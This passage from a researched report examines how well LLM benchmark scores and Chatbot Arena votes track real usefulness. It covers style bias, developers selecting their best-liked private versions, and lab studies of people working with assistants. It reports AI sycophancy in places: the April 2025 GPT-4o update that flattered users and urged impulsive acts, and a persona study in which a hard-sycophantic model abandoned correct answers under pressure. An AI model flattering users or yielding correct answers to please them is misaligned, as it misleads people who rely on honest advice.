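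Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, also found substantial agreement. For each pair of benchmarks, they used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of 20 randomly chosen models. The Arena ranking had a τ of 0.87 with MT-Bench and 0.82 with AlpacaEval 2.0, which both use a language model to grade open-ended answers. Its τ with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was 0.76. Leaving ties aside, this means MMLU put 88% of pairs of models in the same order as the Arena's voters did. But the Arena's τ with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their results on several benchmarks, was only 0.36.

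Perlitz and colleagues also measured how much these figures depend on the choice of models. With small sets of models, the standard deviation of τ approached 0.25, and the agreement between the Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They recommend using at least ten models, and they left out any pair of benchmarks with fewer than five models in common, a minimum that the four Llama 2 models would not have met.

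Studies in smaller languages suggest that a benchmark's content still matters. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared models' benchmark scores with people's votes on the models' answers in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the votes, while scores on Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average. The Basque benchmarks that correlated best with the votes were written in Basque rather than translated from English. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on school exams had a correlation of 0.86 with human preferences, though people judged answers to only 47 questions. Someone choosing an assistant for Basque should look at Basque scores, even though a model that is good in one language is often good in others.

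### A general capability factor

Scores on a multiple-choice exam can predict how people vote on models' recipes and cover letters, partly because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Researchers measure this pattern with principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to the scores of 77 base models on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The second component mostly reflected reasoning, and the third programming.

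They also compared models within families, which are sets of models that one developer builds in the same way at different sizes. For model m in family f,

S_m ≈ θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

where S_m is the model's general capability, C_m is the amount of computation used to train it, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for the family. The fit was very close, with computation accounting for more than 90% of the variation within each family. Llama 2 is such a family, so Schaeffer and colleagues had picked models whose scores were bound to rise together.

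The pattern persists in newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Twelve benchmarks had complete results for 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) estimated that share at 75% for 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) estimated it at 90% for 19 models but covered only five benchmarks.

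In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the dominant factor largely reflects the number of parameters. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after a correction for size, so size explains a good deal of the agreement but far from all of it. Developers of leading models now rarely publish their size, so Zhu used release date instead. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

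A shared factor can make a benchmark look more relevant than it is. Suppose translation scores and votes each have a 0.9 correlation with general capability, and nothing else connects them. Translation scores and votes will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if no voter asks for a translation. A person choosing an assistant can still use the translation score, because it is a fair sign of general capability. But a developer who trains a model only on translation may raise the score without raising general capability. The score is then no longer a good sign of that capability, much as happened with MMLU for the model trained on Flan V2.

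A single capability score also leaves out some real differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis in which Burnham found a second component and named it "Claudiness". Models high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were at the time. Zhu tested whether benchmarks of paid work and tool use measure anything beyond general capability. These benchmarks didn't form a separate factor, but three factors predicted a model's score on them slightly better than one did. That result reversed with statistical methods based on decision trees.

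### Models of the same size

If size were the only link between scores and preference, the correlation should disappear among models of equal size. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this. Ten AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, worked as independent engineers. Each had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into the best assistant it could, without knowing which benchmarks the researchers would use.

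Huang and colleagues then ran the ten new assistants on 20 benchmarks. They invited people at a conference and online to ask their own questions and vote between two anonymous answers. To combine the benchmarks, they measured how far each assistant's score had moved from the base model's score towards that of NVIDIA's own chat version, and took the median over 12 of the tests.

Across ten models, scores on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. With so few models, the correlation is barely statistically significant, and its true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9. Model size can't explain the correlation, because all ten assistants had the same number of parameters. There could still be a common cause, since a skilled engineer may improve both mathematics and conversation. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra ranked first on both measures.

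Individual benchmarks varied widely in how closely their scores matched the ratings. WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to users' requests, had a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had one of 0.82. Two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30, both well within the range of chance. The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth of ten with voters. Its training on long chains of reasoning had helped with competition problems, but in 8.6% of its answers in the arena, the reasoning used up the whole length limit and the system had to prompt it for a final answer.

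Answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, so it predicted them about as well as the benchmarks did, which raises doubts about what votes measure. But when Huang and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the benchmark correlation hardly changed, at 0.72.

In a second stage, each AI engineer received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten assistants narrowed the ratings gap with NVIDIA's version. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to raise an assistant's share of the votes from 50% to 54% against an equally rated opponent. The median gain on benchmarks was only 2% of the distance to NVIDIA's version. Across the ten assistants, changes in benchmark results and changes in ratings had a correlation of −0.19.

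The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points while its benchmark score fell by 18 points. The score fell mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the marking programs required, which wouldn't bother a person reading them.

The 0.73 from the first stage showed that assistants with higher scores were better liked. The second stage tested whether an assistant became better liked as its scores rose, which is what a developer deciding what to work on needs to know. The −0.19 doesn't settle this, because ten models are few and most benchmark results changed too little to reveal a relationship. The results do show that people's preferences can shift noticeably while scores barely change.

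Frick, Li and colleagues also kept model size constant in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B nine times with the same method, each time using a different reward model to pick the better answers, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences predicted the votes better than its accuracy at picking correct answers did. They explain that correctness and preference don't always align. Even so, reward models that were better at recognising correct answers, especially in mathematics, tended to produce better-liked assistants.

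### Choosing between two leading models

Most people choosing an assistant compare two or three leading models, not a leading model with one from three years earlier, and the correlations are weaker among leading models. Perlitz and colleagues found that different benchmarks' rankings matched less closely for models next to each other in the ranking than for models picked at random. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks.

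MixEval shows how large the drop can be. The table lists the five models with the highest Arena ratings in late May 2024.

| Model | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 64.7 | 1287 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.2 | 58.7 | 1258 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.8 | 62.6 | 1256 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.1 | 63.5 | 1248 |
| Yi-Large | 84.4 | 56.8 | 1239 |

MixEval ranks five of the ten pairs in the same order as the voters and five in the opposite order, so its τ is 0, although its rank correlation over the full set of models was 0.93. MixEval-Hard matches the voters on seven pairs and ranks the same model first, but it reverses the order of the middle three.

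Statisticians call this effect range restriction. A bathroom scale that is off by up to two kilograms can tell an adult from a child, but it can't reliably tell which of two similar adults is heavier. The scale is equally accurate in both cases, but the second difference is smaller than its errors. If r is the correlation across all models, the correlation within a narrower group is

r' = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

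where u is the standard deviation of benchmark scores in the narrow group divided by the standard deviation across all models. The formula assumes that preference rises in a straight line with the score, that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and that the group consists of models with similar scores.

The 34 models that have both scores in Ni and colleagues' results have a standard deviation of 11.3 points on MixEval-Hard. For the top five it is 3.4 points, so u is about 0.3. If r is 0.9, then

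r' = 0.27 ÷ √(0.19 + 0.0729) ≈ 0.53

The correlation has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.53 because the models are more alike, though the benchmark is no less accurate. Conversely, adding very weak models can raise a benchmark's correlation with votes, as very bad translation systems sometimes did for BLEU. Ni and colleagues' set of models includes MPT-7B-Chat, which has a rating of 927 and would lose to GPT-4o in about 89% of votes.

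Under the same assumptions, and with bell-shaped scatter, a model that scores two standard deviations higher than another on the benchmark is also better liked more than 99% of the time. This falls to 93% for a gap of one standard deviation and to 56%, little better than chance, for a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation. On MixEval-Hard, a tenth of a standard deviation is 1.1 points, about the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A benchmark that is excellent at ruling out weak models can therefore still be nearly useless for picking the best one.

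Some of the disagreement at the top of the rankings comes from variation in the votes. Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4 Turbo by two rating points, which corresponds to winning 50.3% of votes, so their order could easily have reversed in another month, and no benchmark could reliably predict it.

Picking the wrong model from this group would also have made little difference to the average voter. GPT-4o's 48-point lead over Yi-Large corresponds to winning about 57% of votes between the two. But an average over all voters can hide larger differences for particular people. Someone who uses an assistant mainly for coding might find one of two equally rated models much better. They would learn more from a coding benchmark, or from trying both models on their own work, than from the overall scores.

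## Whether users' votes and ratings measure usefulness

Even a benchmark that predicted votes perfectly would measure usefulness only as well as the votes do. Many of the votes in these comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two answers before they have used either one, for example to cook a recipe or send a letter.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Simply counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look strong. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, π, and assumes that

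P(A beats B) = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

If model A has strength 3 and model B has strength 1, A should win 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of the votes between them. If model C has strength 0.5, A should win 3 ÷ (3 + 0.5), or about 86%, of votes against C, even if users have never compared the two. A program estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. The published rating is a logarithm of strength, scaled so that a model three times as strong as another is rated 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points, higher.

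A single strength score can't show that one model is better at code and another at letters, so the ranking depends on which requests people bring. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. When the requests shifted from the first kind to the second and D dropped out halfway, the ranking of all four models changed. They also found that 205 of the site's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, which meant that many older ratings reflected earlier requests.

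### Length, formatting and tone

LMSYS, the research group behind the site, wondered in 2024 why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group added style to the model:

log(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ × z

β is the natural logarithm of a model's strength, z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ measures how much voters reward length. To get z, LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length and then rescaled the result. Before rescaling, 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a tiny one (0.02). The group added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

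Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual after rescaling, a model whose answer was longer by that much would win 56% of votes against an equally strong model. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, nearly the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models in May 2024.

With these terms included, the ratings estimate how models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting. Among the models that had tied for sixth place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 4th, GPT-4o mini fell to 11th and Grok-2 mini fell to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the top model stayed first.

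The adjusted ranking doesn't reflect content alone either. Written-out reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so the adjustment may remove credit the answer deserves. LMSYS itself gives this example and planned randomised trials to separate the two effects.

A response's length is a poor guide to its correctness. Frick and colleagues tested a simple judge that considers only length. It agreed with 59.8% of Arena votes on hard prompts, compared with 68.6% for the best judges built from language models. On problems with known answers, it picked the correct response only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

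The site's operators, now called Arena (formerly LMArena), also looked at emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them for fun. These win rates don't control for content, so some of the cheerful models may have been better in other ways.

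Some votes depend on things other than the answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported in May 2026 that, in comparisons that began partway through a chat, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now corrects its ranking for both.

### Choosing the version that voters like best

A developer can send several versions of a model to the site, see how voters rate each one, and release only the highest-rated one. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI company Cohere, examined records of two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025 alone.

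The highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 rating points from ten versions, but their main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

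A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The best of ten equally good versions would score about 10 points too high on average, and the best of fifty about 14. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65, so voters would have to like some versions much more than others.

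Such real differences are a bigger problem than luck for anyone who uses the ranking to measure usefulness. LMArena argues that the site helps developers find their best models, which is true if "best" means best liked. But if one of 27 versions wins because its answers are longer and more cheerful, new votes will confirm its lead even if it is no more useful than the others.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena points out that their margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their margins also overlap slightly, but a developer could pass those nine models by releasing the higher-scoring version.

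Developers can also train on the requests they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small base model on data of which 0%, 30% and 70% came from the Arena. On Arena-Hard, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, while their MMLU scores stayed between 64% and 67%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. LMArena replies that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment includes no human votes.

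The flat MMLU scores don't prove that the copies learned only what Arena voters like, since the LLaMA copy trained on Open Assistant also did well on open-ended requests while hardly improving on MMLU. As with InstructGPT, only testing them on requests from another source could show whether they did.

The rules have since become somewhat stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several versions of a model privately. If they then release one, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

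### Llama 4

Meta ran its private tests just before it released the Llama 4 models in April 2025. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had optimised that version for conversation and released a different one for download.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. On 12 April, The Decoder (2025) found that the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

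The fall of thirty places overstates the difference between the two versions, since The Decoder notes that many models' scores were only marginally apart. But anyone who chose Maverick for its rank got a model that voters liked less than the experimental version. Style explains at least part of the difference, because the experimental version also dropped when Arena adjusted the ranking for formatting, emojis and tone. The votes can't show which version would have been more helpful for a practical task, such as filling in a tax form.

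### The GPT-4o update that users liked

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these marks as an additional reward signal when training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

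Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and general usefulness were generally positive. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but some expert testers who talked to the model at length said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy.

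OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

Benchmark scores and user preference agreed in this case, but neither reflected the problem. A high correlation between them is therefore weak evidence that either one measures usefulness, since both can be wrong in the same way.

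OpenAI believes the thumbs data helped to weaken its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of past chats. OpenAI also doesn't report how much worse off users were. Its first account, quoted in Willison (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls their plan to quit their job brilliant, then regret the plan a month later, when nobody asks them for a rating.

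### Four personas of one model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an assistant's accuracy, its users' ratings and the quality of their work. They gave one model, GPT-5.4 mini, different written instructions to create four personas:

- The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement and kept its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Its instructions also told it to stay respectful.
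- The baseline had no special instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona supported the user and raised concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona agreed with the user even at the cost of accuracy.

Naveed and Fain first tested the personas on benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, contains neutral questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each answer and argued for a different one. The ratings in the table are on five-point scales and show how much higher each persona was rated than the objective one, after statistical adjustment. The writing gain is on a scale from 0 to 5.

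| Persona | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Writing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | | | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

An ordinary knowledge benchmark could hardly tell these personas apart, although one of them gave up nearly every correct answer when a user objected.

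The respect and satisfaction ratings come from a study of 200 people. Each talked with one persona about proposals for stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. Neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite agreeable. On one benchmark, the baseline sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

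People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, though the overall difference between personas narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. A fall in confidence isn't obviously bad, since someone who learns of a good argument against their view perhaps should be less sure of it.

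The writing gains come from a second study of 198 other people. Each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They asked their persona for feedback at least twice and then revised the emails themselves. A language model graded the drafts with no indication of which persona had given the feedback. Participants with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

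The four may still have differed in usefulness. The 95% interval for the objective persona's effect on final quality, relative to the baseline, runs from −0.13 to 0.18 points. The average gain from any persona's feedback was only 0.30 points, so the difference could be more than half that gain. The emails were also fairly easy, which left little room for better advice to improve them.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their study can't show that people prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy debates, which often had no correct answer, so the objective persona's main strength was of little use to the people who rated it. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed more than the disagreement itself. Sessions lasted only about three exchanges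 per task, so participants had little time to find out whether an agreeable assistant had misled them.

The results show that satisfaction scores would not have revealed the large differences in how well the personas held on to correct answers. For the emails, though, a person who chose the most pleasant persona would probably have been only slightly worse off.

### Which answers users can judge

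Users' preferences are a reasonable measure of usefulness when their own reaction matters most. Someone who wants a funny poem for their sister's birthday can judge better than an expert which poem suits her, and only the reader knows whether an explanation was clear. Arena voters also wrote the requests themselves, whereas the contractors who judged InstructGPT had to guess what customers wanted.

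Style can also be part of what makes an assistant useful. Arena argues that chat requires communicating well with people, so rewarding formatting and good prose isn't a mistake. An accurate assistant may also do people little good if they find it disrespectful and stop asking it things. The argument for counting style is weaker when voters are only testing the models, since someone who already knows an answer can judge it well but has no use for it. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users lean towards developers and may ask too many puzzles, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

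How much a vote reveals depends on what the user can see when they cast it:

| Request | What the user can judge straight away | What they may learn later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday poem | Whether it is funny and suits the person | Very little |
| Firmer letter to a landlord | Tone, length and whether their own facts are right | Whether the landlord gives way |
| Code for a web page | Whether it runs, if they try it | Whether it has a security hole |
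| Route for an electric car | Whether it fits their dates | Whether the chargers work |
| Explanation of an unfamiliar rule | Whether it seems clear | Whether it is true |
| Advice on chest pain | Whether it is calm and easy to follow | Whether they needed an ambulance |

Users can judge a lot about writing for themselves, but it makes up only about a fifth of ChatGPT requests. Nearly half are for practical advice or information. Users can check some of that advice by following it, as with a recipe, but they seldom do before they vote.

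In *Factuality in the Arena* (2026), Arena measured how far votes reflect factual accuracy. It sampled about 170,000 comparisons, extracted more than two million claims that a web search could check, and had automated search agents estimate whether each was true. In ordinary chats, models made five such claims per answer on average, and 87% were true, which leaves roughly two false claims in every three answers.

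Models that voters liked better were only slightly more accurate. Most of the top models lost rating points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Claude and Gemini models mostly fell or stayed level, while GPT models rose or stayed level. Claims about law and government were the least reliable, and mathematical claims were largely correct. Few people can spot an error in a legal answer without looking it up.

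These figures depend on the search agents, which Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* admits are pedantic. An answer can also avoid false claims by making no claims, so Arena offers a ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. Arena reasons that most people would prefer a very informative answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is entirely true, unless the stakes are extremely high. That seems right for a list of sights in Nice but not for a medicine dose, so no single weight will suit every request.

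Users could also vote later, after trying the advice. Arena has partly moved in this direction for agents, which carry out tasks such as building a spreadsheet. Since June 2026 it has ranked them by what happens in real sessions, including whether users download the files, try again or complain. Until September, according to the changelog, one of these signals gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, but none for making no mistakes. Arena has corrected that, but downloads can still mislead, because a user may download a household budget without noticing that it includes the rent twice.

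## Laboratory experiments with people using an assistant

Laboratory experiments measure how well people do tasks with an assistant, whereas votes and ratings record what people think of its answers. Researchers set tasks with known answers and compare how well the model does alone, how well people do alone, and how well people do with the model. A benchmark measures only the first of these, so a model can score very well and still add little to what people can do without it.

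### Quizzes, summaries and crosswords

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic attempt to test whether models that do better alone also help people more. Their framework, HALIE, records what users type, edit and accept, as well as the final result. They collected 1,015 of these records from people who used one of four models for one of five tasks. Three of the models were versions of GPT-3: the original and two with instruction tuning, one large and one small. The fourth was Jumbo, from AI21 Labs.

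In one task, 342 crowdworkers took a quiz of MMLU questions, with a model's help on half of them. People using the large tuned GPT-3 got 69% of the assisted questions right, compared with 48% to 54% for people using the other models. In a few cases, people did better with a model that was less accurate on its own. On nutrition, the small tuned model was the least accurate of the four on its own, but its users tied for the best result. On US foreign policy, the original GPT-3 was the most accurate on its own and Jumbo was the least, but people did better with Jumbo than with the original GPT-3.

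These reversals are weak evidence, because each subject had only six questions. One more correct answer would have raised a model's own accuracy by 17 points.

The result for summaries is harder to dismiss. Users received a model's one-sentence summary of an XSum article and edited it until it was accurate, relevant and coherent. Separate judges, who only read the summaries, marked 89% of the small tuned model's as consistent with the article, but only 65% of the large tuned model's. Users still edited the small model's summaries more, changing about 16 words on average, compared with 12 for the large model's. The small model tended to copy long passages from the article, which probably kept its summaries accurate but made them a poor starting point.

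The system also gave each model the user's earlier edits. As a session went on, people edited the large model's summaries less and the small model's more. Rating summaries one at a time doesn't measure whether a model learns what its user wants.

When people solved crosswords with an assistant, their ratings of its helpfulness did not always match how well they did. Users rated the large tuned model the most helpful on all five puzzles, but filled in significantly more correct letters with it on only one. On another puzzle, they did significantly worse with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that confident, fluent mistakes misled people. For example, the small tuned model gave the United States as the winner of the 2018 World Cup.

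### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reports a much larger version of the quiz experiment. It used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and the main study had 650 paid participants. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A random half could use the chatbot straight away, and the rest first had to answer each question themselves. Including two pilot studies, the dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

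Participants earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could word it as they liked. The researchers disabled copying and pasting of the question because people usually have their own questions in their heads, not on the screen.

Chang and colleagues tested each model alone by giving it the complete question and answer options 50 times and letting it reply freely. The table compares each model's accuracy in this test with the accuracy of people working alone and of people who could use the chatbot straight away.

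| Subject | Model | Model alone | People alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 86% |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 40% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 46% | 67% |
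| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 79% | 72% |

In maths and physics, GPT-4o was much more accurate than the participants. They did far better with it than alone, but 7 to 21 points worse than GPT-4o did by itself. Many of them asked unclear or incomplete questions, so GPT-4o often answered differently than when it was given the full text.

The same thing happened with Llama, but Llama made more mistakes, and participants also caught some of them. In maths, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people with Llama did about as well as Llama alone. On moral scenarios, people alone were much better than Llama, and they mostly kept their advantage when using it. Their accuracy was 7 points lower with Llama than without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

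MMLU is usually scored by having the model reply with a single letter. These scores differed from people's accuracy with the model by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points when the model replied freely. Even with free replies, the correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and people's accuracy with the model was only 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been at least 0.88 if people's accuracy had simply matched the model's.

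On its own, GPT-4o was on average 25 points more accurate than Llama. People using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people using Llama, or 5 points if they answered first themselves. But the Llama group happened to be about 3 points better without help, which makes Llama look more useful than it was. Compared with working alone, people gained about 20 points on average with GPT-4o and 8 with Llama. GPT-4o's advantage in usefulness was therefore about 12 points, roughly half its advantage on the benchmark.

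*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with a model did worse on average than the better of the two would do alone. People with GPT-4o were about 10 points less accurate than GPT-4o alone, but still much more accurate than people without it.

### Programmers

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more models in *The RealHumanEval* and measured time as well as accuracy. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without a model, and the others used one of seven models through a chat window or autocomplete. The models didn't see the task description, so users had to explain what they needed.

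Programmers without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The average was 78 seconds lower with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds lower with CodeLlama 34B and 60 seconds lower with GPT-4o, though only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. With CodeLlama 7B, the weakest model, the average was 10 seconds higher. No group completed significantly more tasks than the group without a model, perhaps because 35 minutes left little time for extra tasks.

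People tended to work faster with models that had better benchmark scores, but the time saved was not proportional to the gain in score. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may bring little practical benefit beyond a certain point.

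That may be true, but groups of 25 to 35 people are too small to establish it. The 95% interval for the first time saving runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and for the second from −11.2% to 24.6%. These intervals overlap, so the larger benchmark gain could easily have produced the larger time saving.

The effect also depended on the task. Models seemed to reduce the time spent on data manipulation by 26.3% and on editing existing code by 17.1%, but increased the time spent on algorithmic problems by 11.4%. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so models helped least on the tasks closest to the benchmark.

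Users rated CodeLlama 34B 3.3 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 4.2 for CodeLlama 7B, although they worked faster with the 34B model. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as CodeLlama 7B or GPT-3.5, and several people complained about the wait. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preference doesn't track performance. But CodeLlama 34B accounts for much of the mismatch, and the chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 got the highest ratings and also saved time.

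### Medical decisions

The largest gap in performance between models alone and people using them comes from a randomised medical study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and others (2026). *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, which is separate from the review of 445 benchmarks. Tested alone, the language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases.

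This loss of about 60 points is far greater than the 21 points GPT-4o lost in college maths, its largest loss in *ChatBench*. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but one likely reason is that people describing symptoms have to decide which facts matter, while people copying out a maths problem can include every number. These figures compare people using the models with the models working alone, so they don't show whether the models helped.

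### Where correct answers get lost

A model that answers correctly alone can fail to help a person in three ways:

1. The user leaves out something the model needs.
2. The model doesn't ask for it.
3. The user misreads or rejects a correct answer.

Omissions seem to cause most of the losses in *ChatBench*. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which a participant using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone had got right all 50 times. GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 43% of them and a wrong one in 21%. In 69%, the user's first real message wasn't a close restatement of the question, and users often left out information that a maths problem needed. The ban on pasting probably made this more common. GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentages are approximate.

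Real requests commonly lack detail too, and an assistant can often fix this by asking for it. Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models ask. In July 2026, they sent scripted messages from four imaginary patients to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's current chat model. One patient reported vomiting and guessed that it was food poisoning. The patient mentioned only later having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which together can mean an emergency.

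All three models responded to the first message with home-care advice. None of the replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines, and one included no questions. Across the four patients, the models gave advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 conversations. The other three conversations were with a patient who opened with chest pain, and every model responded with warning signs and questions.

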